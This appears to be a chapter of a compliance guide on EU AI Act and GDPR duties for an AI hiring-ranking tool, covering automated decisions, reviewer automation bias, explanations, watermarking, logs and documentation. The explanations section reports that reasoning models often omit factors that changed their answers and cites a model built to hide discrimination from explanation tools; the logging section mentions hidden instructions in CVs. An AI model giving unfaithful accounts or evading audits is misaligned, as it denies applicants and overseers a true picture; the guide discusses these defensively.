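For item (c), the score is only the model's rating of the application against the job description, but a recruiter could easily read a score of 80 as an 80% chance that the applicant will do the job well. The company can test the label by showing the screen to recruiters who have never used the tool and asking them to pick the score's meaning from four options. If many choose the wrong one, the label needs to change.

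Item (e) requires the system to halt in a "safe state", a term that is open to interpretation. Suppose a recruiter notices a mistake in the job description after the tool has scored 150 of 400 applications. Stopping the server would leave a partial ranking on the screen, and rejection emails might still go out. The company could define the safe state as one where all applications remain available in order of arrival, nobody sees a score and the system sends no messages.

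Item (b) is the hardest to test because it requires only awareness. A banner saying "AI can make mistakes" arguably satisfies the wording but may not change how recruiters work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. An employer that gives a recruiter one afternoon for 400 applications causes much of the over-reliance itself.

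### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It isn't limited to AI, so it can also cover a fixed rule that rejects everyone without a driving licence.

The CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice, largely stopped companies from avoiding Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. Many had assumed that this would work. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held. It told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

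The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in granting credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The referring court also pointed out that if only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it lacked the information.

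The employer using the ranking tool is the controller for both the scoring and the hiring decision, so that gap doesn't arise in the same way. The employer is responsible for the score and needs the software company's help to explain it. If the software company instead built its own database of scored candidates and sold the scores to employers, its position would be close to SCHUFA's.

Whether the score plays a determining role depends on what recruiters do, and the tool's logs can show that. Suppose an employer fills 50 vacancies in a year and receives 400 applications for each. The tool shortlists 1,000 of the 20,000 applications. Recruiters read 500 of the other 19,000 in the random samples and open another 150 on their own initiative. The employer therefore rejects 18,350 applications, about 97% of those not shortlisted, without anyone reading them.

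For those people, the score probably is the decision. Recruiters choose carefully among the top 20, but that doesn't help the applicant in 21st place. The random sample helps the employer find faults in the tool, but it gives a human reading only to the ten people in it. SCHUFA concerned credit, so an employer could argue that hiring is different, but the recital that the court relied on gives "e-recruiting practices without human intervention" as an example.

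The employer could also argue that recruiters are free to open any application. The data protection authorities rejected this kind of argument in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which the EDPB has endorsed. Under those guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority to change the result and actually considers the case.

The employer can have someone read every application before rejecting it, which takes 20 hours per vacancy at three minutes each. Or it can accept that the decisions are automated and rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22(2): necessity for a contract, authorisation by law, or explicit consent. Under the 2018 guidelines, automated shortlisting may be necessary when a vacancy attracts tens of thousands of applications. With only 400, the argument for necessity is weak. Consent is also doubtful, unless applicants who refuse get an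 equally good chance by another route.

If the employer relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) gives applicants the right to have a person intervene, to put their point of view and to contest the decision. The rejection message should therefore let applicants request a review, and the tool should queue these requests for a recruiter who has not seen the score. The tool should send automated rejections while interview places remain, because a review that succeeds after the employer has filled the job is of little use. The test submits a review request for an invented applicant, has the recruiter uphold it and checks that the tool can still issue an invitation.

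Article 22(4) also prohibits basing the decision on special category data, unless the applicant has given explicit consent or the law allows it for a substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in both cases. A sentence about an illness must therefore be removed before the model scores the text.

The proposed GDPR amendments could change this. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the Commission's proposal would stop framing Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft of the member states' compromise dropped the change. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the employer has to follow the current article and the SCHUFA ruling.

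### Whether reviewers catch errors

Having a recruiter read every application helps only if the recruiter can disagree with the tool. Experiments give reasons for doubt.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misclassified more than half of the images for which they needed to overrule the suggestion.

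Recruitment shows a similar pattern. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. A reviewer who is fair when working alone may therefore pass on a tool's bias.

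A better AI tool can make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that helped them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. The software company should therefore repeat its tests with recruiters when the model improves as well as when it worsens.

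Some design choices reduced the problem. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or request it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance more than adding only an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may choose the wrong one. In the hiring experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

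None of these studies tested the ranking tool, and the meal task is very different from hiring. They do suggest starting with the ten random applications that the tool already shows recruiters without scores. Showing them before the ranking would make recruiters form their own view first.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clear standards for when oversight is "effective", or for when overseers recognise their own bias. A checklist can confirm that a warning exists, but only a trial with people can show whether it works. Suppose 24 recruiters each handle ten invented vacancies. In three of the ten, the team has moved a clearly qualified applicant below the shortlist, which makes 72 planted errors:

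| Screen | Planted errors found | Correct shortlistings wrongly overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking appears at once | 11 of 72 (15%) | 2% |
| Random applications first | 29 of 72 (40%) | 3% |

The second column of results matters because recruiters could find every planted error by distrusting the tool completely. In this illustration, the new screen is clearly better, but recruiters still miss 60% of the errors. The company therefore cannot rely on recruiters to make up for low recall, and it should record this in its risk register.

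### Who takes the blame

If reviewers miss most errors, requiring a reviewer may mainly provide someone to blame. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for faulty tools.

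Supporters of Article 14 can reply that the AI Act places its duties on the two companies, not on the individual recruiter. Article 14 also adds to the rules on risk, data and accuracy rather than replacing them, and Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These points answer the legal side of the objection, but a manager can still ask the recruiter why she approved a bad shortlist.

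One way to deal with that is to look for mismatches between responsibility and control while writing the requirements. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, propose a method with four steps:

1. Describe the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see.
2. Describe each person's role by their authority and the way they interact with the system.
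3. Pair the system with each role and look for a *responsibility gap*, where someone is answerable for a result they cannot understand or influence.
4. Derive requirements that close the gap, some for the software and some for people.

In one example, an AI assistant reviews contracts in a law firm. A paralegal approves its suggestions but cannot see what they are based on, and a senior lawyer supervises from a distance. Under the requirements the method produces, the software must show its sources and the paralegal must check them. The software must also keep detailed logs, which the senior lawyer must audit periodically.

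Applying the method to the ranking tool shows that the recruiter can change the shortlist but lacks the time and evidence to know when to do so. The software company can address the lack of evidence by showing the passages of a CV that concern each job requirement. Only the employer can provide the time, so the hours per vacancy become a requirement owned by the head of recruitment. If the employer later halves those hours, the record shows who made that decision.

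Mao and colleagues tested the method on 24 people, 17 of them students, who each wrote requirements for two medical tools. Independent experts rated the results from 1 to 5. The average rating for consistency was 4.46, compared with 3.67 for a standard method, while completeness was almost unchanged (3.67 compared with 3.63). The method therefore seems to help people organise oversight requirements better, but not find many more of them. It took participants only about a minute and a half longer. However, they all appear to have used the standard method first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The experts also rated documents, so the results don't show whether the resulting oversight would catch more errors.

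### What a rejected applicant may ask

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with its significance and expected consequences. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation in Article 86 and a duty to notify people in Article 26(11):

| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 | AI Act Article 26(11) |
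|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Controller | Deployer | Deployer |
| When | On request | On request | Without a request |
| What the person learns | The logic, significance and expected consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | That the employer uses a high-risk system in decisions about them |
| If a person really made the decision | May not apply | Applies | Applies |

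Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it mainly helps applicants whose case falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It depends on the high-risk classification, so 2 December 2027 is the sensible date to plan for.

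In the leading case on what an explanation must contain, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

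An explanation has to describe the procedure "actually applied" to the applicant's CV. The software company replaces its model every month, so an explanation produced with the current version may describe a procedure that wasn't used to score that CV. The tool therefore has to record which version produced each score, and the company has to be able to run that version again.

Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal. A controller that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. The employer's contract should therefore oblige the software company to hand over its prompt and scoring rules for that purpose.

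### How far explanations reflect the model

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a share of the result. The simplest way to calculate one is to remove a part and score the application again. Suppose a nurse mentions intensive-care experience in both her CV and her cover letter, and scores 74. Removing either mention leaves the score at 74, but removing both lowers it to 58. Testing one mention at a time would therefore suggest that her experience had no effect on her score. SHAP, a widely used method, averages over the orders in which the parts could be added. Each mention adds 16 points if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so each gets 8 points.

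SHAP's explanation is more sensible, but it still depends on how the model behaves on odd, incomplete CVs that nobody submitted. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building a model that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that such methods generate, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

A *counterfactual* states a change that would have led to a different result, which is close to what the court suggested. The team can verify it by making the change and running the model again, several times if the scores vary. This confirms the effect of that one change only. Many others might also have worked, and the company chooses which to disclose. Some are useless to the applicant, such as "if you had five more years of experience". A counterfactual can also expose a fault that belongs in the company's risk register, for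 example if removing a career break from the CV puts the applicant on the shortlist.

A plain description of the procedure covers the data used, the steps, the cut-off and the recruiter's part. The company can make this description fully accurate because ordinary code and written instructions determine everything in it. It doesn't show how the language model weighed the text, but it may be most of what the applicant needs under Article 86, which requires an explanation of the system's role.

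A language model asked to explain its own score will give a fluent answer, but the answer may leave out factors that affected the score. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the company should not present a model's explanation as the reason for a rejection unless it has tested whether such explanations reflect what determined the score.

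The most defensible answer combines a description with a verified counterfactual. For an applicant whose rejection was automated, the employer could write (the details are illustrative):

> An AI tool compared your CV and cover letter with the job description and gave your application 66 out of 100. A recruiter read the 20 highest-scoring applications, the lowest of which scored 71. Nobody read yours before we rejected it. The job requires a German language certificate, and the tool found none in your application. When we added one and ran the tool again, your score rose to 73. If you have a certificate, or disagree with the result for another reason, you have until 14 March to ask a recruiter to read your application.

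The applicant can check this against her own CV and act on it. Most employers will dislike telling her that nobody read her application, and having to do so may push them to change the process more than any guideline would.

### Telling people that they face an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. It divides the duties as follows:

| Duty | Who owes it |
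|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider |
| Tell people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer |

The duty to disclose text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

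The provider's two duties probably do not apply to the ranking tool as described. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, exclude decision-support systems whose users only see the output and cannot interact with them directly. They also exclude systems that only rank existing content, and outputs that are short sequences of numbers.

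A chatbot that asks applicants about gaps in their CVs would be different. The notice must reach them at the start of the first interaction at the latest. The European Commission considers several common solutions insufficient on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a vague name such as "assistant"
- a general statement that the website uses AI
- a technical statement that the system uses a large language model

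A notice above the input field reading "You are chatting with an AI system" would be enough. Testers should check that it works with a screen reader. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI system if an applicant asks, so testers should ask in several ways and languages.

The duty does not apply if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission would apply this exception to an internal HR assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI. It would not fit a public chatbot, because some users may have little experience of AI. The duty also does not apply if a recruiter properly reviews the AI's draft and sends the message personally, because the applicant is then dealing with the recruiter. Clicking "send" on 200 drafts without reading them would not count as proper review.

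### Marking synthetic content

If the company adds a feature that writes summaries of applicants or drafts rejection emails, the marking duty may apply because the tool then generates text. The guidelines exclude internal systems that extract and structure data, but only if they don't summarise it. A narrow exception covers business software only if its output is strictly technical and stays within the provider's and deployer's organisations. Rejection emails don't qualify because they go to applicants. Summaries of applicants stay within the organisations but are hardly technical, so the company would be wise to plan for marking them.

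As well as marking the content, the provider must make a means of detecting the mark available to people who may see the content. The solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. Robustness covers both ordinary edits and deliberate attacks. According to the European Commission (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

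Providers that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* can use its measures to demonstrate compliance, while other providers have to show that their own are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. According to the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission gave the code a positive opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so on 9 July. The code requires at least two layers of marking, such as metadata and a watermark, according to the law firm Freshfields. One layer is enough for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, and for AI inside closed physical products.

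### How well marks survive

Metadata is easy to read and easy to lose, since a screenshot leaves it behind. A *watermark* is part of the content itself. For text, a common method by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and other tokens before each word, and makes the model favour the green ones. A detector with the key counts them and calculates:

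z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens and γ is the share that would be green by chance. With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens with 130 green ones gives z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 times. A text of 50 tokens with nearly the same share, 33 green ones, gives z ≈ 2.3, which unmarked text would reach about once in 80 times. A short rejection email may therefore be too short for reliable detection, even if the watermark works well.

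Editing weakens the signal further. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the same group had people thoroughly paraphrase watermarked text. The detector then needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

Image watermarks survive cropping and compression better than deliberate attacks. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added noise to watermarked images and had a generative model rebuild them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by RivaGAN, a method built to resist ordinary edits, while simpler attacks removed at most 3%. In a removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, the winning team erased 95.7% of the watermarks with little effect on image quality.

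Marking works best on content that nobody has tried to disguise, and a missing mark is no evidence that a person made the content. The provider can still set a useful acceptance criterion for how often the detector must find the mark, at a fixed false-positive rate, after the edits that users normally make, such as pasting a draft into an email program and changing a sentence. It should report the test results by text length, because an average that includes long documents would hide failures on short emails.

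## Logs, technical documentation and instructions for use

The employer that rejected 18,350 applications unread could discover this only because the tool had logged which ones its recruiters opened. Event logs are one of four kinds of record that the two laws require for the ranking tool:

| Record | Who keeps it | Main readers | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs (AI Act Article 12) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Engineers, the employer's overseers, authorities on request | At least six months |
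| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Authorities, and any outside body that assesses conformity | Ten years |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider writes them, deployer follows them | The employer's managers and recruiters | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Records of processing (GDPR Article 30) | Controller and processor | Data protection authority on request | No fixed period, but always current |

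### What the logs must make possible

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other high-risk systems should record.

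It names purposes instead. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events relevant to each of these:

| Purpose | Events in the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks and substantial modifications | Unreadable files, failed calls to the language model, every change of model or prompt |
| The provider's monitoring after release | Scores, shortlistings, overrides |
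| The deployer's monitoring of operation | Applications opened, rejections, use of the stop button |

A substantial modification is an unplanned change after release that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Punzi and colleagues also ask how the provider logs uses outside the intended purpose, for example when an employer screens executives with a tool meant for screening engineers. The ranking tool could log the type of vacancy the employer selects, which would reveal an internal promotion if the employer labels the vacancy honestly.

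Some compliance tools supply a fixed list of log fields. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework that uses AI agents to find compliance gaps, treats a system ID, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, an operator ID and risk flags as mandatory. The list is sensible, but Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't include it, so a missing field is not automatically a breach.

A log can also have a complete set of fields and still be useless. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without supporting human oversight. For example, "shortlist changed, 14:02" doesn't show whether a recruiter made the change or a late application triggered a new ranking. The team can avoid this by first writing down the questions an investigator would ask, such as which version scored an applicant and whether anyone opened the application before rejecting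 it. The acceptance criterion is that a colleague who didn't build the tool can use the log to answer those questions for a test applicant.

### A log entry for the ranking tool

Scoring and review happen at different times, so the tool writes a new entry for each and never edits an old one (the values are illustrative):

| Field | When the tool scores | When a recruiter overrides |
|---|---|---|
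| Time (UTC) | 6 March 2028, 09:14:22 | 7 March 2028, 14:02:51 |
| Event | Application scored | Added to shortlist |
| Vacancy | V-2093 | V-2093 |
| Application reference | K7Q-4M2 | K7Q-4M2 |
| Tool release | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Model version | February 2028 | February 2028 |
| Prompt version | 17 | 17 |
| Text fingerprint | 9c41e7 | – |
| Score and rank | 66, 31st of 400 | 66, 31st of 400 |
| Recruiter | – | R-08 |
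| Opened the application first | – | Yes |
| Reason (optional) | – | Relevant experience missed |

The version fields let the company rerun the procedure it applied if a rejected applicant asks for an explanation. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the extracted text. The code changes if the text does, so the team can check that it is using the same text the model scored. If the system calls a supplier's model, the entry should also include the version the supplier reports.

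The application reference is a random code, and the company stores the table that links codes to applicants separately. A code calculated from the applicant's email address would be weaker, because anyone with a list of addresses could calculate the same codes and match them.

Recruiters who give a reason pick it from a short list, because a free-text box would lead to comments such as "just back from maternity leave".

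The log excludes names, CVs, cover letters and the full prompt. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to decide whether to record only metadata or the full content. Full content helps an investigator see exactly what the model received, such as hidden instructions in a CV, but it also puts a second copy of every CV into a system that engineers search daily. The reference and the fingerprint are normally enough while the application still exists. If the tool detects a possible attack, it can copy the content to a restricted store with its own deletion date.

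Recruiters can see the history of their own vacancies, and the head of recruitment can open individual entries to investigate a complaint. The software company's on-call engineers can read entries but not the table that identifies applicants. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 21 of the AI Act, under which authorities can demand the logs that the provider controls. Under the GDPR, applicants can request the entries about themselves.

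The log also contains personal data about recruiters. If a manager used it to rank recruiters by how often they disagree with the tool, the recruiters would probably stop disagreeing. The employer can prohibit this in writing and give managers only totals.

Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. Lawfully deleting an entry would also break the chain, so the tool keeps a separate chain for each vacancy and deletes the whole chain at once.

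### Six months against 180 days

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* places log retention in Article 18, but that article sets the ten-year retention period for documentation. Confusing the two periods could lead a provider or deployer to keep applicants' data in the logs for ten years.

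The GDPR's storage limitation principle sets no fixed period, so it is debatable whether it "provides otherwise". It probably doesn't, because a legal duty to keep logs for six months is a reason to keep them. On this reading, the GDPR limits what the logs contain and how long beyond six months anyone may keep them.

The conflict arises in the ranking tool because the employer has decided to delete every application, with its score, 180 days after the vacancy closes, but the logs must be kept for six months, which is always 181 to 184 days. If a vacancy closes on 31 March 2028 and a recruiter last changes the shortlist that day, the tool must delete the application and the score on 27 September but keep the log entry, which repeats the score, until 30 September.

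The log therefore needs its own deletion rule. The tool deletes a vacancy's log 180 days after the vacancy closes or six months after the last entry, whichever is later. It deletes the table linking codes to applicants on day 180, along with the applications. For the last three days, the log contains scores that the company can no longer easily connect to anyone. The company should still treat them as personal data, because the recruiters' codes remain and an unusual combination of details could identify an applicant. Early entries are kept longer than six months for the same reason the employer keeps the applications. If an applicant brings a discrimination claim, the employer suspends deletion of the records it needs, including the link to the applicant.

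An applicant may ask for erasure before the six months are over, but the GDPR lets an organisation keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, so the log entry can stay until then. The obligation to keep logs does not apply to the tool until December 2027, so before that date the employer needs another reason to keep the entry, such as security or the ability to explain its decisions. When a contract ends, a processor must normally delete or return the customer's data, but the GDPR makes an exception for data that EU law requires it to store.

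The existing deletion test searches the database, the file store and the search index, so it would miss a CV in the logs. CVs commonly end up in logs through error messages, because software that crashes often copies the text it was processing into the log. The team can submit an invented CV with a distinctive phrase, make the tool crash while reading it and search the logs for that phrase. The test fails if the phrase appears.

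### Annex IV, heading by heading

The provider must complete the technical documentation before it sells the system and keep it up to date afterwards. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Most of the raw material already exists somewhere in the project:

| Part of Annex IV | Artefact that can supply it | What a person adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Statement of purpose, release notes, screenshots, instructions for use | What the screen hides by default, such as applicants below the shortlist |
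| 2(a) Development methods and third-party tools | Code history, component list, prompt files | Why the team chose this model and these settings |
| 2(b) Design specifications | Requirements, records of design decisions | Assumptions, trade-offs, rejected alternatives |
| 2(c) Architecture and computing resources | Architecture diagram, server configuration, usage reports | How the components combine to produce a score |
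| 2(d) Data | Provenance records, coverage report, labelling instructions | Why the data suit the purpose |
| 2(e) Human oversight | Interface requirements, results of trials with recruiters | Whether the measures are enough |
| 2(f) Planned changes | Release plan, retraining scripts | The limits within which monthly retraining must stay |
| 2(g) Validation and testing | Test plan, test data description, reports | Interpretation and signature |
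| 2(h) Cybersecurity | Threat model, penetration test report | Which weaknesses remain |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Accuracy by group, input specification | Foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| 4. Performance metrics | Acceptance criteria | Why recall suits this tool |
| 5. Risk management | Risk register | Reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| 6. Changes over the lifecycle | Change log | Which changes are relevant, and why |
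| 7. Standards | List of standards applied | How the tool meets the requirements without a harmonised standard |
| 8. EU declaration of conformity | Copy of the declaration | Signature |
| 9. Monitoring after release | Monitoring plan | Which results call for action |

Under 2(b), Punzi and colleagues ask which business targets the tool optimises for, such as a shorter time to hire, and how the provider checked that those targets do not violate applicants' rights. Their toolkit omits 2(d) because the recruitment system they studied uses a supplier's model without further training. The software company, however, retrains its model, so the ranking tool's documentation needs 2(d).

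Part 2(g) requires test logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, so an automated report is incomplete until someone signs it. The test logs also create a privacy problem, because the company must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If it tested recall on 400 real applicants, the documentation should contain coded results and no CV text, and screenshots should show invented people. The company should delete the table that identifies the applicants when the test data expire.

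It is unclear whether each monthly release restarts the ten years. The safer choice is to save a copy of the documentation with every release and keep it for ten years from that release. The company could then show an authority what it knew at the time. After ten years it would have 120 copies, which is a manageable amount of text.

### Instructions that an employer can follow

The employer normally sees the instructions for use, not the technical documentation. Article 13 requires these instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They cover the intended purpose, the declared accuracy figures, known risks, the input the system needs, human oversight and maintenance. They also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

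For the ranking tool, part of them might read (the details are illustrative):

> The tool cannot read scanned CVs. It puts them in a separate list without a score, and a recruiter must read each one. A cover letter that mentions a career break can lower an applicant's score. Before you open the ranking, read the ten applications the tool has selected at random.

Article 26 obliges deployers to use a high-risk system in accordance with its instructions, so every instruction for a recruitment system adds to the employer's duties. A provider may therefore be tempted to write "carefully review every application" in the manual, even when it sells the product as a way to avoid that work. A reviewer can compare the instructions with the sales material and with the time recruiters have to follow them.

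The company can test the instructions on an HR manager who has never used the tool. The manager gets five tasks, such as dealing with a scanned CV or exporting the log for one vacancy, and the company rewrites any passage that leads to a mistake. The accuracy figures in the instructions should come from the same test report as those in the Annex IV technical documentation, because otherwise the two documents will eventually give different figures.

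### Records of processing

Article 30 of the GDPR requires controllers to keep an inventory of their processing activities. Each entry must include the purpose, the categories of people and data, the recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it must also include deletion periods and a general description of security measures. A single entry can cover an activity such as ranking applicants, regardless of how many are ranked.

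The employer has such a line. The software company keeps a shorter record of the processing it does for each employer. It also keeps a controller's record for training its own model. The exemption for smaller organisations is unlikely to help either company, because the ranking happens regularly and probably puts applicants at high risk.

Logs should have their own line in the inventory because their purpose, readers and deletion date differ from those of the applications. An engineer can generate much of the inventory from the list of data stores and the deletion settings. The data protection officer can then compare it with the privacy notice for applicants.

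### Generating the documentation

Version control, which stores each change to the code with its author and date, can supply version numbers, prompts and the change history. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a tool that captures evidence while a model trains. A developer wraps the tool around a training script, and it records the installed software, the hardware, and fingerprints of the data and the finished model. In *AIGen*, Pepe and D'Amici (2026) generate an inventory of datasets, models and software from the records of MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning experiments.

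The release process can then block a version if a part of Annex IV is empty or if the documentation names a different model from the one in the release. These checks help keep the documentation current, which *AI Cards* (2024) identifies as difficult, but they cannot supply the reasons for a change. The code history may show that a developer lowered the model's temperature from 0.7 to 0 on 3 May, but it includes the reason only if the developer wrote it down. The change request can ask for the reason, which takes a minute to record and may be impossible to reconstruct two years later.

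### What templates and language models have achieved

Templates can help people see what to write. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) offer separate templates for data, models and applications, which refer to each other and are kept under version control. They interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers, and revised the templates in response. Eight raised duplicated information as a problem, and seven worried that the templates would overwhelm someone working on a single task. The 13 participants without a legal background were unaware of the Act's documentation requirements. Some developers did not see why they should record training settings.

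Participants found the templates more concrete than older questionnaires, and their feedback suggested that developers would mainly record what their tools capture as they code. These are opinions from a small group recruited partly through participants' contacts. The researchers did not measure whether the finished documents were correct or would satisfy an authority.

Studies of *model cards*, short structured summaries of a model's uses, performance and limits, do measure correctness. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used language models for two tasks on 48 public models. The first was rearranging existing cards to fit a standard template. The median card lost 4.5% of its statements. At that rate, a document with 300 statements would lose about 13, so someone has to compare the new version with the old.

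The second task was to write cards from scratch, using each model's files and any associated research paper. Of the 48 cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the rest had a median of one inaccurate section. The generated text differed most from the originals in sections that need judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Papers contributed far more than configuration files.

Toma and colleagues chose popular models with long, detailed cards, which probably made the task easier than documenting an unpublished product. The ranking tool has no research paper, so its design records would have to supply the information instead. If the team never wrote down why it removed dates from CVs, any reason a language model gives would be a guess. The earlier *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) similarly found that generated cards were more complete and easier to understand, while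 cards written by people often scored higher for accuracy and references.

Language models can also look for gaps in a draft. *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 and 4's assessments of documentation for systems that evaluate credit and estimate medical expenses with the views of three legal experts. ChatGPT alone did poorly, especially on long documents. Assessments by DoXpert, a tool that first retrieves the relevant paragraphs, correlated moderately with the experts' views. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are little evidence of what is possible now.

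However, one weakness in the method does not depend on the model. When a document was too long for ChatGPT, the software split it into pieces and kept the highest score for each question, so a good answer on page 10 would hide a contradiction on page 90. A team that builds its own checker should also make it search for conflicting statements.

For the ranking tool, a language model can reasonably arrange existing material, draft the descriptive parts and list what is missing. The people who made the decisions should write down the assumptions, limits and reasons for accepting risks. They should also check every figure, because giving an authority incorrect information can itself lead to a fine.

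### The simplified form for smaller companies

Since 2024, the AI Act has allowed small and medium-sized companies to provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. The AI Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps, which ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) describes as companies with under 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. The software company, with 150 staff and €40 million in turnover, already qualified before the extension.

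Under the amended Article 11 in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that chooses this route must use a form that the Commission "shall establish". As of early December, the Commission did not appear to have issued the form. Until it does, the software company has to plan to meet the full Annex IV requirements.

The form may save less work than its name suggests, because it simplifies how a company presents the information but the company still has to test the tool, manage its risks and keep the evidence. The Act also requires only notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess conformity, to accept the form. The provider normally assesses a recruitment tool itself, so no notified body will see the documentation. A market surveillance authority may see it, and can ask for the evidence behind a short answer. If the company organises its records by Annex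 IV heading now, it can fill in the form from them later.

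## Building on another company's model

The ranking tool's technical documentation has to describe the language model behind the scores, which another company developed. The AI Act still makes the software company answerable for the whole tool. If the model marks down applicants with foreign degrees, the software company can't just refer an authority to the supplier. It has to find the fault, reduce the risk and document both, even if it never learns how the supplier trained the model.

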